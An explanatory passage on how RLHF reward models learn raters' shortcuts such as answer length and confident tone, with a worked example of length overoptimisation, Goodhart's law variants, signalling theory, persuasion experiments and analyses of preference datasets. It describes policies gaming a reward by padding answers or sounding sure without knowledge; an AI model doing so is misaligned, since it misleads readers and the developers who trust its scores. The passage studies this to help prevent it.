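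Log-odds give lopsided pairs a lot of weight. If raters pick the long answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds is −0.09. A few long answers with errors that everybody notices can therefore offset a mild lean toward length. Errors that a rater has to look up, like the advice about the refrigerator, don't offset it.

### Learning the rater's rule

A learner can allow for a rater's shortcut if its model of the rater includes that shortcut. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, tested this in a simulation. Each item had two features, and its true value was the first feature plus 0.8 times the second. The learner had to estimate both weights from two noisy measurements of value and all 45 comparisons among ten items. A simulated person made the comparisons by take-the-best, using an order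 of features learned from the true values and deciding by the first feature that differed by more than a small threshold.

One version of the learner assumed that the comparisons followed the true values apart from random flips. The comparisons made its estimate more precise, but most of the probability ended up away from the true weights. Another version avoided this error. For each possible pair of weights, it worked out the order in which a person with those weights would use the cues, then checked how well that rule matched the comparisons.

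The first version went wrong because it treated take-the-best choices as noisy weighing. If the features were weighed, a second feature with a weight of 0.8 should often overrule the first. Under take-the-best, it never does when the first feature separates the items, so a learner that assumes weighing has to conclude that the second feature hardly matters.

This was one small simulation, and the learner knew exactly what kind of rule the person used. Even so, the learner couldn't recover information that the person's choices didn't contain. Weights of 1 and 0.3 would put the cues in the same order as weights of 1 and 0.8, and so produce nearly the same choices. Much of the information about the second weight had to come from the two direct measurements, which in AI training would correspond to answers that somebody has checked. Peltola and colleagues left a test on human decisions for later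 work.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, learned rules from real people. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, 15 people in one study and 40 in another. For each participant, the model learns how that person edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or turning a number into a yes or no, and then adds up the edited features. Cousins and colleagues also simulated five deciders whose rules they knew. The table shows how often three of the models correctly predicted choices they had not trained on.

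| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated deciders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Learned editing rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |

One simulated decision-maker gave a patient one point for having any dependents and another for having waited more than six years. The learned curves correctly rose at one dependent and after six years. Logistic regression could not show either jump because it fits a straight line to each feature.

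The new model predicted the real participants' choices about as well as logistic regression did, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two describes how people decide. Even a correct description would not solve Ana and Ben's problem. One participant treated having one dependent almost the same as having several, which might be a moral conviction or a way to save effort. The participants also saw a list of four or five numbers, whereas an answer about bread comes with no list of the features a rater might have noticed.

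### A worked example of training on length

So far the answers have stayed the same. The following example uses invented numbers to show what can happen when training changes them.

Let l be an answer's length and q the quality of its content. Among the starting model's answers both are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.3. Very long and very short answers are a nuisance to the reader, so the true value of an answer is

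V = q − 0.05·l².

Length is a modest but real cue in this pool, since the longer answer is better in about 60% of pairs. The nuisance is hard to notice because it lowers quality by less than 0.05 for two answers in three. Suppose raters judge by length and the reward model learns to score by length alone, so the reward is l.

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(l/β). Write t for 1/β. Multiplying a normal curve by e^(tl) only moves it, since

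e^(−l²/2) · e^(tl) = e^(t²/2) · e^(−(l − t)²/2).

Mean length therefore rises by t. Quality equals 0.3·l plus a part unrelated to length, which the reweighting doesn't touch, so mean quality rises by 0.3t. The mean of l² rises by t². Altogether,

gain in true value = 0.3t − 0.05t².

| Rise in mean length, t | Rise in quality | Added cost of length | Gain in true value | Longer answer is better in |
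| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% of pairs |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 40% |
| 8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 35% |

Training on length alone helps at first. The gain peaks at t = 3, falls to zero at t = 6, and is a loss of 0.8 at t = 8. The reward rises the whole time, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady progress.

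Shapira and colleagues prove that a light push toward higher reward changes the average of any property roughly in proportion to that property's covariance with the reward. The covariance of length with true value starts at 0.3, so the first push toward longer answers raises average true value. Once the policy's mean length has risen by t, the covariance across its answers is 0.3 − 0.1t. It reaches zero at t = 3, and past that point longer answers are worse on average.

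Developers can't see this in the original comparisons, where the longer answer is still better 60% of the time, however far the policy has moved. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a gap between measurement and optimisation, because developers test a reward on one collection of answers while training produces another.

### What decides the outcome

We can replace the two invented constants with letters. If one standard deviation of length adds c units of quality, and a length of l subtracts a·l², the gain is ct − at². It peaks at t = c/(2a) and falls back to zero at t = c/a.

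The constant c depends on whether the policy can produce length without quality. The formula for the best policy only reweights answers that the starting model could already write, so at any given length, informative and padded answers keep their old proportions. Real training adjusts the model's parameters step by step, and padding may be an easy habit to strengthen. If c drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the gain peaks at only 0.05, at t = 1. If padding brings no quality, training does harm from the first step. A confident tone is probably closer to this case than length is, since sounding sure requires no extra content.

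The constant a describes how the value of length changes at the extremes. If a were zero, longer answers would keep getting better, and the rater's shortcut would be a good target. Value might also rise and then level off, in which case further training on length would achieve nothing but would not make the answers worse.

Finally, t measures how hard the developer optimizes, which depends on β and on the scale of the scores. The best estimate of quality from length alone is 0.3·l. With β at 1/8, using l as the reward would raise mean length by 8 and lower true value by 0.8, while using 0.3·l would raise mean length by 2.4 and true value by 0.43.

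If a rater always picks the longer answer, a steeper slope of reward against length always makes the recorded choices more probable, so training on the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the gap between scores until something else stops it. If the rater sometimes picked the shorter answer by mistake, the slope would stay finite. So the more consistently raters choose by length, the more strongly the reward model pushes the policy toward longer answers.

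Best-of-n selection increases length much less in this example. Keeping the longest of 16 answers raises mean length by 1.8, and keeping the longest of 1,000 raises it by 3.2, which is close to the best point. Reaching 6 would take more than 500 million draws. The same reward can therefore be fairly safe for choosing among answers but harmful for training under a light penalty.

### Goodhart's law

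Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens, and the example of answer length helps tell them apart.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a proxy is never perfectly correlated with the goal. Selecting for length also selects for whatever makes answers long without making them good, so quality rises by only 0.3 for each standard deviation of length. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls it the easiest kind to correct, because one can expect less from the proxy. Regressional Goodhart also can't explain the loss at t = 8. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model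 Overoptimization* (2022) shows that if the proxy is the sum of the goal and an independent error, both normally distributed, the goal keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the pattern. The 0.05·l² term produces this effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses length as an example. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is always better, then apply this to answers far longer than any it was trained on. The paper attributes the rise and later fall of true scores in its experiments mainly to this effect. A developer can't correct for it just by expecting lower true scores, because ordinary answers barely show where the pattern ends.

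*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy directly without changing the goal. Having a lot to say may make an answer both long and good, but adding words doesn't give the writer more to say. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who raises students' grades by altering them. Choosing long answers corresponds to c = 0.3 above, and making answers longer corresponds to c = 0.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals knowingly exploits the proxy. Padding answers doesn't require this. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its models too weak for such strategies and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

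A policy that pads its answers can show several of these failures at once, and some do more damage than others. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is merely useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on how the gap between goal and measure is distributed. Harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning very large gaps are not especially rare. A reward model that is usually a little wrong about length is therefore less worrying than one that is nearly always right but occasionally wrong by a huge amount.

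### Proxies that leave something out

In the worked example, we assumed that length has a downside. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why such downsides are common. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine optimizes a proxy that includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs, so improving one attribute without limit eventually means giving up another.

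Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to 7.1 and leaves the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1.

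Under the general theorem, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is typically true when each attribute matters less the more of it there is, or takes more and more resources to increase. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. If the omitted attributes have a tolerable minimum, the loss is limited.

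An answer also draws on limited resources, mainly the reader's time and attention. Additional paragraphs about crust and crumb use up both, and a reward for length accounts for neither. The damage may well be limited, since an annoyed reader can stop reading, but false advice can do much more damage if the reader follows it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can avoid the loss by revising the proxy often enough, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the current situation. In the worked example, a developer could stop at t = 3 and collect new comparisons, but these would correct the proxy only if the raters noticed that length no longer indicated a better answer. Raters who judged true value would pick the longer answer only half the time, and the new reward model would stop rewarding length. But raters who go by length would still pick the longer answer every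 time, and the new model would keep rewarding it.

### Cheap and costly signals

Signalling theory, a branch of economics and biology, helps explain why length was ever a good sign of quality. It studies how an observable feature can carry information about a hidden one when the sender wants to look good. Its central idea is that the feature must be harder to produce for senders who lack the hidden quality.

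Michael Spence's 1973 model of education is the standard example. Suppose able workers produce 2 units, other workers produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. A year of education costs able workers 0.5 and the others 1, and it teaches nothing useful. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 years of education and 1 to everyone else. Able workers study because they keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get otherwise. The others don't study because they would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Education then reveals ability perfectly. If a year cost everyone 0.5, everybody would study and employers would learn nothing about ability from education.

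A long, detailed answer from a person is to some extent a costly signal, because it takes more effort to write without knowing the subject. An experienced baker can write six paragraphs about bread in a few minutes, while someone who knows nothing about it has to do research or make things up. Raters may have learned to trust length from human writing, where this difference in effort was real. A language model uses about as much computation to write a paragraph of invented detail as a paragraph of accurate detail. A confident tone takes almost no effort whether the detail is accurate or invented, which makes it close to what economists call cheap talk.

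The KL penalty discourages longer answers, but it doesn't make length a useful cue again, because it penalizes departures from the starting model whether or not the added words are true. To separate good answers from bad ones, a penalty has to be larger for the bad ones, and checking answers for errors can make it so. Suppose a confident tone gains a wrong answer 1 point if the rater misses the error and loses it 4 points if the rater catches it. Once raters catch more than one error in five, sounding confident lowers a wrong answer's average score, while right answers can still sound confident without risk.

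## Experiments on people: length and confidence as signs of quality

People used length and confidence to judge what others told them long before chatbots existed, so much of the evidence on these cues comes from the psychology of persuasion. In a typical experiment, students read one of two versions of a case for some proposal, for instance with few arguments or with many, and the researchers compare how far each version changes their opinions. The students aren't rating AI answers, but the researchers can change one feature at a time, which they can't do with a record of ordinary ratings.

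### Three arguments or nine

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published the best-known of these experiments in 1984. As Catapano recounts in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, undergraduates read an editorial that gave three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a campus policy. The policy mattered either a little or a lot to the student. When it mattered little, nine arguments persuaded more than three, whether they were strong or weak. When it mattered a lot, nine strong arguments persuaded more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded less than three weak ones.

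Petty and Cacioppo explain such results in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* by distinguishing two routes to persuasion. People on the central route think through the arguments, while people on the peripheral route rely on a simple cue, such as an expert source or the number of arguments. Cues matter more when people are less willing or less able to examine what they read. The bread rater, who won't eat the bread, has little motivation or ability to do so. Petty and Cacioppo don't consider relying on cues foolish, since nobody has time to examine every message they receive in a day.

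Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, describes an economic choice between judging a message by a simple rule and examining its arguments. The rule saves effort but leads to more mistakes, so people examine the arguments when they value a reliable opinion more than the effort saved. To test this, Chaiken asked 207 students to read an interview with a university administrator and analysed the answers of 183. The administrator gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. Earlier in the interview, he had said either that he enjoyed working with undergraduates or that he didn't.

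Students who expected to discuss the proposal later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. The other students were more persuaded by the likable administrator, and the number of arguments made no difference.

Uninvolved students therefore followed the number of arguments in one experiment and ignored it in the other, possibly because Chaiken gave them a more conspicuous cue, a man who had just praised or insulted people like them. In a third experiment, by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), students with little at stake mainly followed the expertise of the source. Uninvolved readers seem to rely on whichever cue is easiest to see. Raters usually don't know which model wrote an answer, so the cues left to them are length, layout and tone.

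*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* gives some reason for caution about these results. It describes another comparison of nine arguments with three, in which the highly involved students voted on their own exam questions. The arguments were of moderate quality, and neither their number nor the students' involvement had a significant overall effect on any measure.

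Other researchers have repeated a related experiment with many more participants. It tested whether the quality of arguments matters more to people who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records a replication in which 2,365 participants found strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, but the difference was not reliably larger among those who enjoyed thinking. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports a further attempt, with 1,219 people at nine sites and a revised procedure, which found the expected pattern, though much smaller than in the experiment it repeated. These replications varied neither the stakes nor the number of arguments, so they don't test the 1984 result, but they are a reason to trust the direction of the early findings more than their size.

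According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), Petty and Cacioppo called a set of arguments "strong" if students who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts, so a false argument could count as strong. The experiments therefore show that involved readers pay attention to content, but not that they end up with more accurate beliefs.

### More words with the same content

People may prefer nine arguments to three partly because nine usually contain more information. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested length more directly. They started from Chaiken's suggestion that people may learn a rule that "length implies strength" if the strong messages they have seen tended to be longer and more detailed. In the terms used for the German cities, these people have learned a cue and a rough idea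 of its validity.

In the experiment, 120 psychology students first listed facts they knew about environmental preservation and things they had done about it. Wood and colleagues used the length of each list to measure how much the student could recall. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview with a graduate student who opposed preservation. In every version he gave three arguments, which averaged about 160 words each in the long versions and about 75 in the short ones, with essentially the same information. Some students read arguments supported by facts from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. Others read arguments like the claim that a third world war would leave no future generations to enjoy the environment.

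The table shows the students' opinions afterwards on a 15-point scale, where higher numbers are closer to the speaker's view. The figures are simple averages of the group means.

| What the student could recall | Long | Short | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| A moderate amount | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| A lot | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

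Among the students who knew least, the extra words moved opinion by 1.5 points, and the quality of the arguments made no significant difference. Among those who knew most, quality affected opinion but length didn't. However, each group had about 40 students, and the difference between the groups in the effect of length was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that length persuades people who know little about a topic than that knowledge protects people from being persuaded by length.

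The students also rated the speaker as more expert when he used more words, but they didn't rate his arguments as any more valid. The bread rater likewise took length as a sign of expertise.

Giving more reasons can also make an author seem biased. Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala showed 369 people an Instagram post that recommended a brand of iced coffee for either three or nine reasons. People who read nine reasons thought the author knew more about the coffee but was also more biased. The two impressions largely cancelled out. The brand's rating rose slightly, and interest in trying the coffee didn't rise. In a similar experiment with 374 people, ten positive reviews of a restaurant by one person were no more persuasive than a single review.

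A third experiment with 969 people varied the number of reviews by the same person from one to ten. Suspicion rose as soon as there was a second review, and 84% of participants said they would expect only one. Catapano concludes that people judge how many is too many by what they consider normal. This suspicion may protect readers of chatbot answers less well. Someone who writes ten reviews of a restaurant might own it, but a chatbot that writes a long answer has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and people expect chatbots to write a lot.

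Padding can also backfire by making a strong argument less persuasive. In the experiments in *The paradox of argument strength*, this happened when clearly weak arguments were added to a strong one for building a railway or having a health check. Readers seemed to average the arguments instead of adding them up. But they had to notice that the extra arguments were weak, and someone who doesn't bake wouldn't notice that the advice to refrigerate bread is weak.

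### When confidence carries information

Confidence is a useful cue when people sound surer about things they are more likely to get right. Suppose a friend is right 70% of the time, and sounds sure in 80% of the cases where she is right and 40% of the cases where she is wrong. She is then right 82% of the time when she sounds sure and 44% of the time when she hesitates. If she instead sounded sure 95% of the time whether she was right or wrong, she would be right 70% of the time however sure she sounded, so her confidence would not help us judge her answers.

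Thomas and McFadyen named this idea the "confidence heuristic" in a theoretical paper in the 1990s. In their model, people express confidence in proportion to what they know, and listeners believe them in proportion to the confidence they express. The model applies to people with a common interest, such as a couple choosing a house. A buyer who is told by a used-car dealer that a car will last five more years has good reason to ignore how confident the dealer sounds, even though the dealer may know a lot about the car.

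Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested both parts of the heuristic with real money. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One partner had a computer-made picture that looked a lot like the suspect, and the other's picture didn't look much like anyone. They could talk for two minutes but couldn't show each other their pictures. Each earned 40 pence if both chose the right face, 20 pence if they agreed on a wrong one and nothing if they disagreed.

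The partner with the good picture persuaded the other in 61% of trials, and the partner with the poor picture did so in 32%. We can estimate the effect of discussion by comparing the results with a pilot study in which people chose alone. People with a poor picture found the right face 7% of the time alone and 60% of the time after talking to a partner who had a good one. People with a good picture found it 73% of the time alone and 66% after talking. Discussion therefore helped the partner with the poor picture far more than it hurt the other.

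A second experiment with 82 students replaced the faces with simple shapes that the pairs had to match by size. The partner with strong evidence now prevailed in 86% of trials and the other in 8%. The effect was about as strong in a third experiment with 78 students, whether they spoke in person or typed messages. The typed result matters for AI answers because typed messages have no voice or facial expression, so their wording and timing must be enough to persuade. Partners with strong evidence tended to suggest an answer first, and Pulford and colleagues think this may itself be persuasive.

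However, the students could also describe what they saw, and in the first experiment they did so at length, down to the shape of an earring. Some of the persuasion may have come from these details rather than from tone. The researchers also didn't tell anyone in the pairs to sound sure without good evidence, and raters may well face answers that sound this way.

### Confidence without knowledge

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price, 2004) reports three experiments, run with Eric Stone, that separated confidence from knowledge. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the stocks he gave a 70% chance of rising did rise. The other gave more extreme chances than his results justified.

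The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Stone's university announced before the paper came out that the advisers had judged 24 stocks and that two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one (Wake Forest University, 2001). The students also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence raised their estimate of how often he had been right.

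Suppose two advisers each predict the right direction for 70% of stocks, but one always says he is 70% sure and the other always says he is 95% sure. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the gap between the stated chance and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. The average error is 0.21 for the first adviser and 0.27 for the second. Someone who only needs to know which stocks to buy loses nothing by hiring the overconfident adviser, but someone deciding how much to invest may lose a lot.

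Gaertig and Simmons (2023) write that some advisers knowingly give overconfident advice because they expect to benefit from it or to be penalized for admitting uncertainty. They also cite evidence that people more often choose advisers who give precise estimates. This suggests that an AI answer giving an exact temperature for storing bread may impress a rater even if the number is made up.

### What a speaker's record changes

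Confidence is less persuasive when listeners can compare it with the facts. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in a mock trial. Confident witnesses were more credible at first. But when part of the testimony turned out to be wrong, a witness who had been sure of that part lost more credibility than one who had been unsure of it. Pulford and colleagues, summarising later work, report that people presume confidence reflects accuracy until feedback shows that a speaker is badly calibrated.

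The students who compared stock advisers seem to contradict this, because they could have checked the forecasts against the outcomes. The likely explanation is that comparing 24 stated chances with 24 results takes effort, while anyone can see that a witness swore to something false. Gaertig and Simmons claim only that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones at least when feedback on accuracy is not easily available. They cite experiments by Sunita Sah and colleagues that paid participants for accuracy. When feedback was missing or costly, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser sounded, the less interested participants were in buying the adviser's record, which would have shown whether that confidence was justified.

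Ten checked answers are usually enough to distinguish a source that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. The first has a 74% chance of getting at least nine of the ten right, while the second has a 5% chance. But a rater who compares unlabelled answers can't build up a record for each model, and often never learns whether the chosen answer was correct. Rating work therefore resembles the condition in which confidence had the most influence.

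A developer could change this by labelling the models and reporting the results of later checks. Raters might then trust a model because of its reputation and read its answers less carefully, much as Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students trusted an expert.

### Assertive answers from language models

Hosking and colleagues tested how confidence affects crowdworkers' judgments of AI answers, a task much closer to ordinary rating work. They told language models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and uncertain. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. The workers, all native English speakers recruited through Prolific, saw the answers but not the instructions. One group scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Together they made 7,200 judgments of 1,500 answers,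 including quality checks.

The instructions might have changed how many errors the answers contained, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer.

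The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed with complexity. Tone swayed the workers more, though it was little guide to accuracy, so raters can't be relied on to pick the more valid of two visible cues.

Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer sounded and its score for quality. If both were normally distributed, the more assertive answer would have the higher score in about 74% of pairs, by the formula for a single cue. But good answers may simply sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores. The deliberate changes in tone are better evidence of cause, although the cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers testing the hypothesis also counted the "true" errors themselves,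 and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

In another part of the study, some workers were shown an answer that the same model had written to a different question. They marked it down for relevance, as they should have, but they also rated it as more likely to contain factual errors and to contradict itself, although neither fault depends on the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion first and let it influence their judgment of each detail. Separate scores for accuracy and style may therefore be less independent than a developer hopes.

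### Longer explanations and programming answers

In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, participants read a language model's answer to a multiple-choice or short-answer question, along with an explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People also overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Their estimates improved when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities.

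This repeats the result Wood and colleagues found forty years earlier, but with a machine as the speaker. The task still differs from paid rating because the participants judged one answer at a time. A rater who sees a long answer next to a short one may notice the difference in length more, but may also notice that the answers disagree and check them.

Kabir and colleagues directly compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from the website Stack Overflow with answers that people had written there. Hosking and colleagues report that, in the 2023 version of the study, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, but programmers still preferred its answers 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues attribute this preference to ChatGPT's verbose, chatty style.

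The human answers won most of the comparisons, although people often cite these numbers as proof that style beats substance. Multiplying the two percentages also doesn't show how often someone chose a wrong answer, because the programmers may have preferred ChatGPT mainly where it was right. Only a dozen programmers took part. The error rate is out of date, since the models of 2023 made many more programming mistakes than current ones do. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and a later section covers people misled by models trained on their approval.

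People who have a tool for checking facts may still trust a fluent explanation. Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims with the help of either a search system or a language model's explanations. People worked faster with the explanations than with search and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations that were wrong. A rater who uses an AI assistant to check facts under time pressure could therefore end up trusting the assistant instead of the longer answer.

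### Does anyone really use one cue?

None of these experiments shows that a particular person decided by one cue. If longer messages move the average opinion by a point, everybody may have given length a little weight, or a third of the readers may have judged by length alone. A person who weighs every cue will choose the same option as a one-cue rule in most pairs, as Şimşek's datasets showed, so choices alone are weak evidence of how people made them.

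Psychologists also disagree about whether following a cue is a separate kind of thinking. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two routes. They argue that people treat both a speaker's expertise and a detailed argument as evidence, and that cues seem to work differently mainly because experimenters have made them short and simple and the arguments long and complicated. If they are right, a rater who goes by length is reasoning normally from the evidence that is quickest to read, and making the facts just as quick to read should help.

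Arndt Bröder tested the take-the-best rule in four experiments with 210 participants, published in 2000. The rule fitted up to 28% of participants in one experiment and 53% in another, and more people used it when they had to pay for information. In 2003, Ben Newell and David Shanks let people buy cues before choosing between the shares of two companies. When the cues cost more, more people stopped at the first cue that distinguished the companies, but many still bought information that the rule does not use. In a related study with Nicola Weston, only a third of participants followed all of the rule's steps.

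In these tasks, people were given a list of cues and had a chance to learn how valid each one was. Raters of AI answers have neither advantage. The effect of charging for cues should carry over more easily, and it suggests that raters will rely on length more often when checking takes longer or when they earn a fixed amount per comparison. But a person who bought only one cue in the share-picking task could choose the best one, while a rater who wants to save effort has to use whichever cue takes no effort to see.

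It isn't obvious which raters would be less swayed by confidence. Palmeira and Heath's *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025) found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain. Yet in one of Price and Stone's experiments, people who enjoyed thinking were more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. Both results can be right, because enjoying thinking is a different trait from stopping to question a first impression. A company that chose raters who enjoy thinking could therefore make the problem worse.

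A minority of raters who judge by one cue can affect a reward model. Suppose that 30 out of 100 raters always pick the longer answer, while the other 70 judge quality and make mistakes 10% of the time, whichever answer is longer. When the longer answer is better, 93 raters pick it. When the shorter one is better, 37 pick the longer. The majority is right both times, so a developer who looks only at majorities will see nothing wrong. But a reward model fitted to the individual choices gives an answer about 1.6 points for being better and 1.0 for being longer.

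## Statistics of collected ratings and public votes

We knew that 30 of the raters in our example always picked the longer answer because we had invented them. A real dataset contains only the choices, so researchers measure features of both answers in each pair and look for the ones that predict which answer won.

### What a coefficient means

The usual tool is logistic regression, which in a simple form is

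P(rater picks A) = σ(β·z + γ·x).

Here z is the difference between A and B on some feature, such as how confident they sound, and x is their difference in length. Researchers usually divide each difference by its standard deviation to make the coefficients comparable. If β is 0.5 and two answers are equally long, the one that sounds more confident by one standard deviation wins 62% of the time.

This is a Bradley-Terry model in which a few named features replace the reward model's score, so the coefficients give a rough idea of what a reward model could learn from the same choices. They are weaker evidence of how the raters chose. If length correlates with quality at 0.3, raters who always recognise the better answer and ignore length will still pick the longer one in 60% of pairs. A regression on length alone will then give length a positive coefficient. Adding quality to the regression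 would remove this effect, but developers rely on raters because they can't measure quality directly.

A regression also can't detect a preference about a feature that is the same in both answers of every pair. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. They compare two datasets whose raters were both told to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and these differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differ more in content and less in style. Formatting therefore has more chances to decide the winner in PRISM, regardless of how much the raters care about it.

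Anyone who tests enough features will find some that predict the winner by chance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) guards against this by looking for patterns in one part of the data and keeping only those that also appear in the rest. It then checks whether a trained model uses each pattern. In a collection of sentence pairs, some of which contradict each other, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a model trained on the pairs may not rely on the word. Of ten such patterns, one model relied on nine and another on only six, although both were trained on the same data.

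### Length in the summarisation data

Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI were already correcting for length in 2020, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had raters compare the results with summaries that the posts' writers had added. The models' summaries were longer, which might have explained their wins. To estimate how often each model would win at equal length, they fitted a logistic regression on which model had written the summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. The correction lowered the models' win rates by about five percentage points. The largest model still beat the human summaries about 65% of the time, so length explained only a small part of its success.

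*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that any two raters in this project agreed on 72% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's own researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. They seem more likely to have disagreed because each had missed something the others had seen than mainly because some like long summaries and others don't, since discussion should do little to change such preferences. However, people who discuss a question also tend to give in to one another.

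Gooding and Mansoor show two pairs of summaries that 22 raters judged. In one pair, both summaries are about whether a road trip should revisit childhood places or go somewhere new. One is 33 words long and the other 23, and the votes split evenly. In the other pair, all 22 raters chose the summary that was two words shorter, because the longer one garbled the story. Length evidently didn't decide either comparison. But raters can read a summary of a sentence or two completely in a few seconds, which makes judging it a different task from judging six paragraphs about bread.

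*DecipherPref* (Yebowen Hu and colleagues, 2023) analysed human judgments released by OpenAI. What raters liked most varied with the task, but they fairly consistently gave their lowest preference to outputs that were too brief, went off topic or contained invented facts. A single coefficient for length can't represent this pattern because it averages a strong dislike of short answers with a weaker dislike of long, rambling ones. The coefficient may be positive even if no rater likes extra words.

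### The same feature in different datasets

Movva and colleagues derive features from the data, whereas most studies of this kind start with a list of features that the researchers expect to matter. They first turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild each difference from 32 features, of which only four are active on average. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature, and a second model checks the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, they regress the raters' choices on each feature while controlling for word count.

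They applied this to seven datasets. The table shows some of the results. Each number is the percentage-point change in how often an answer wins when it has the feature and its length stays the same.

| Dataset | Feature | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's conversations) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
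| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Says that the answer depends on the person | +1 |
| LMArena (public votes) | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |

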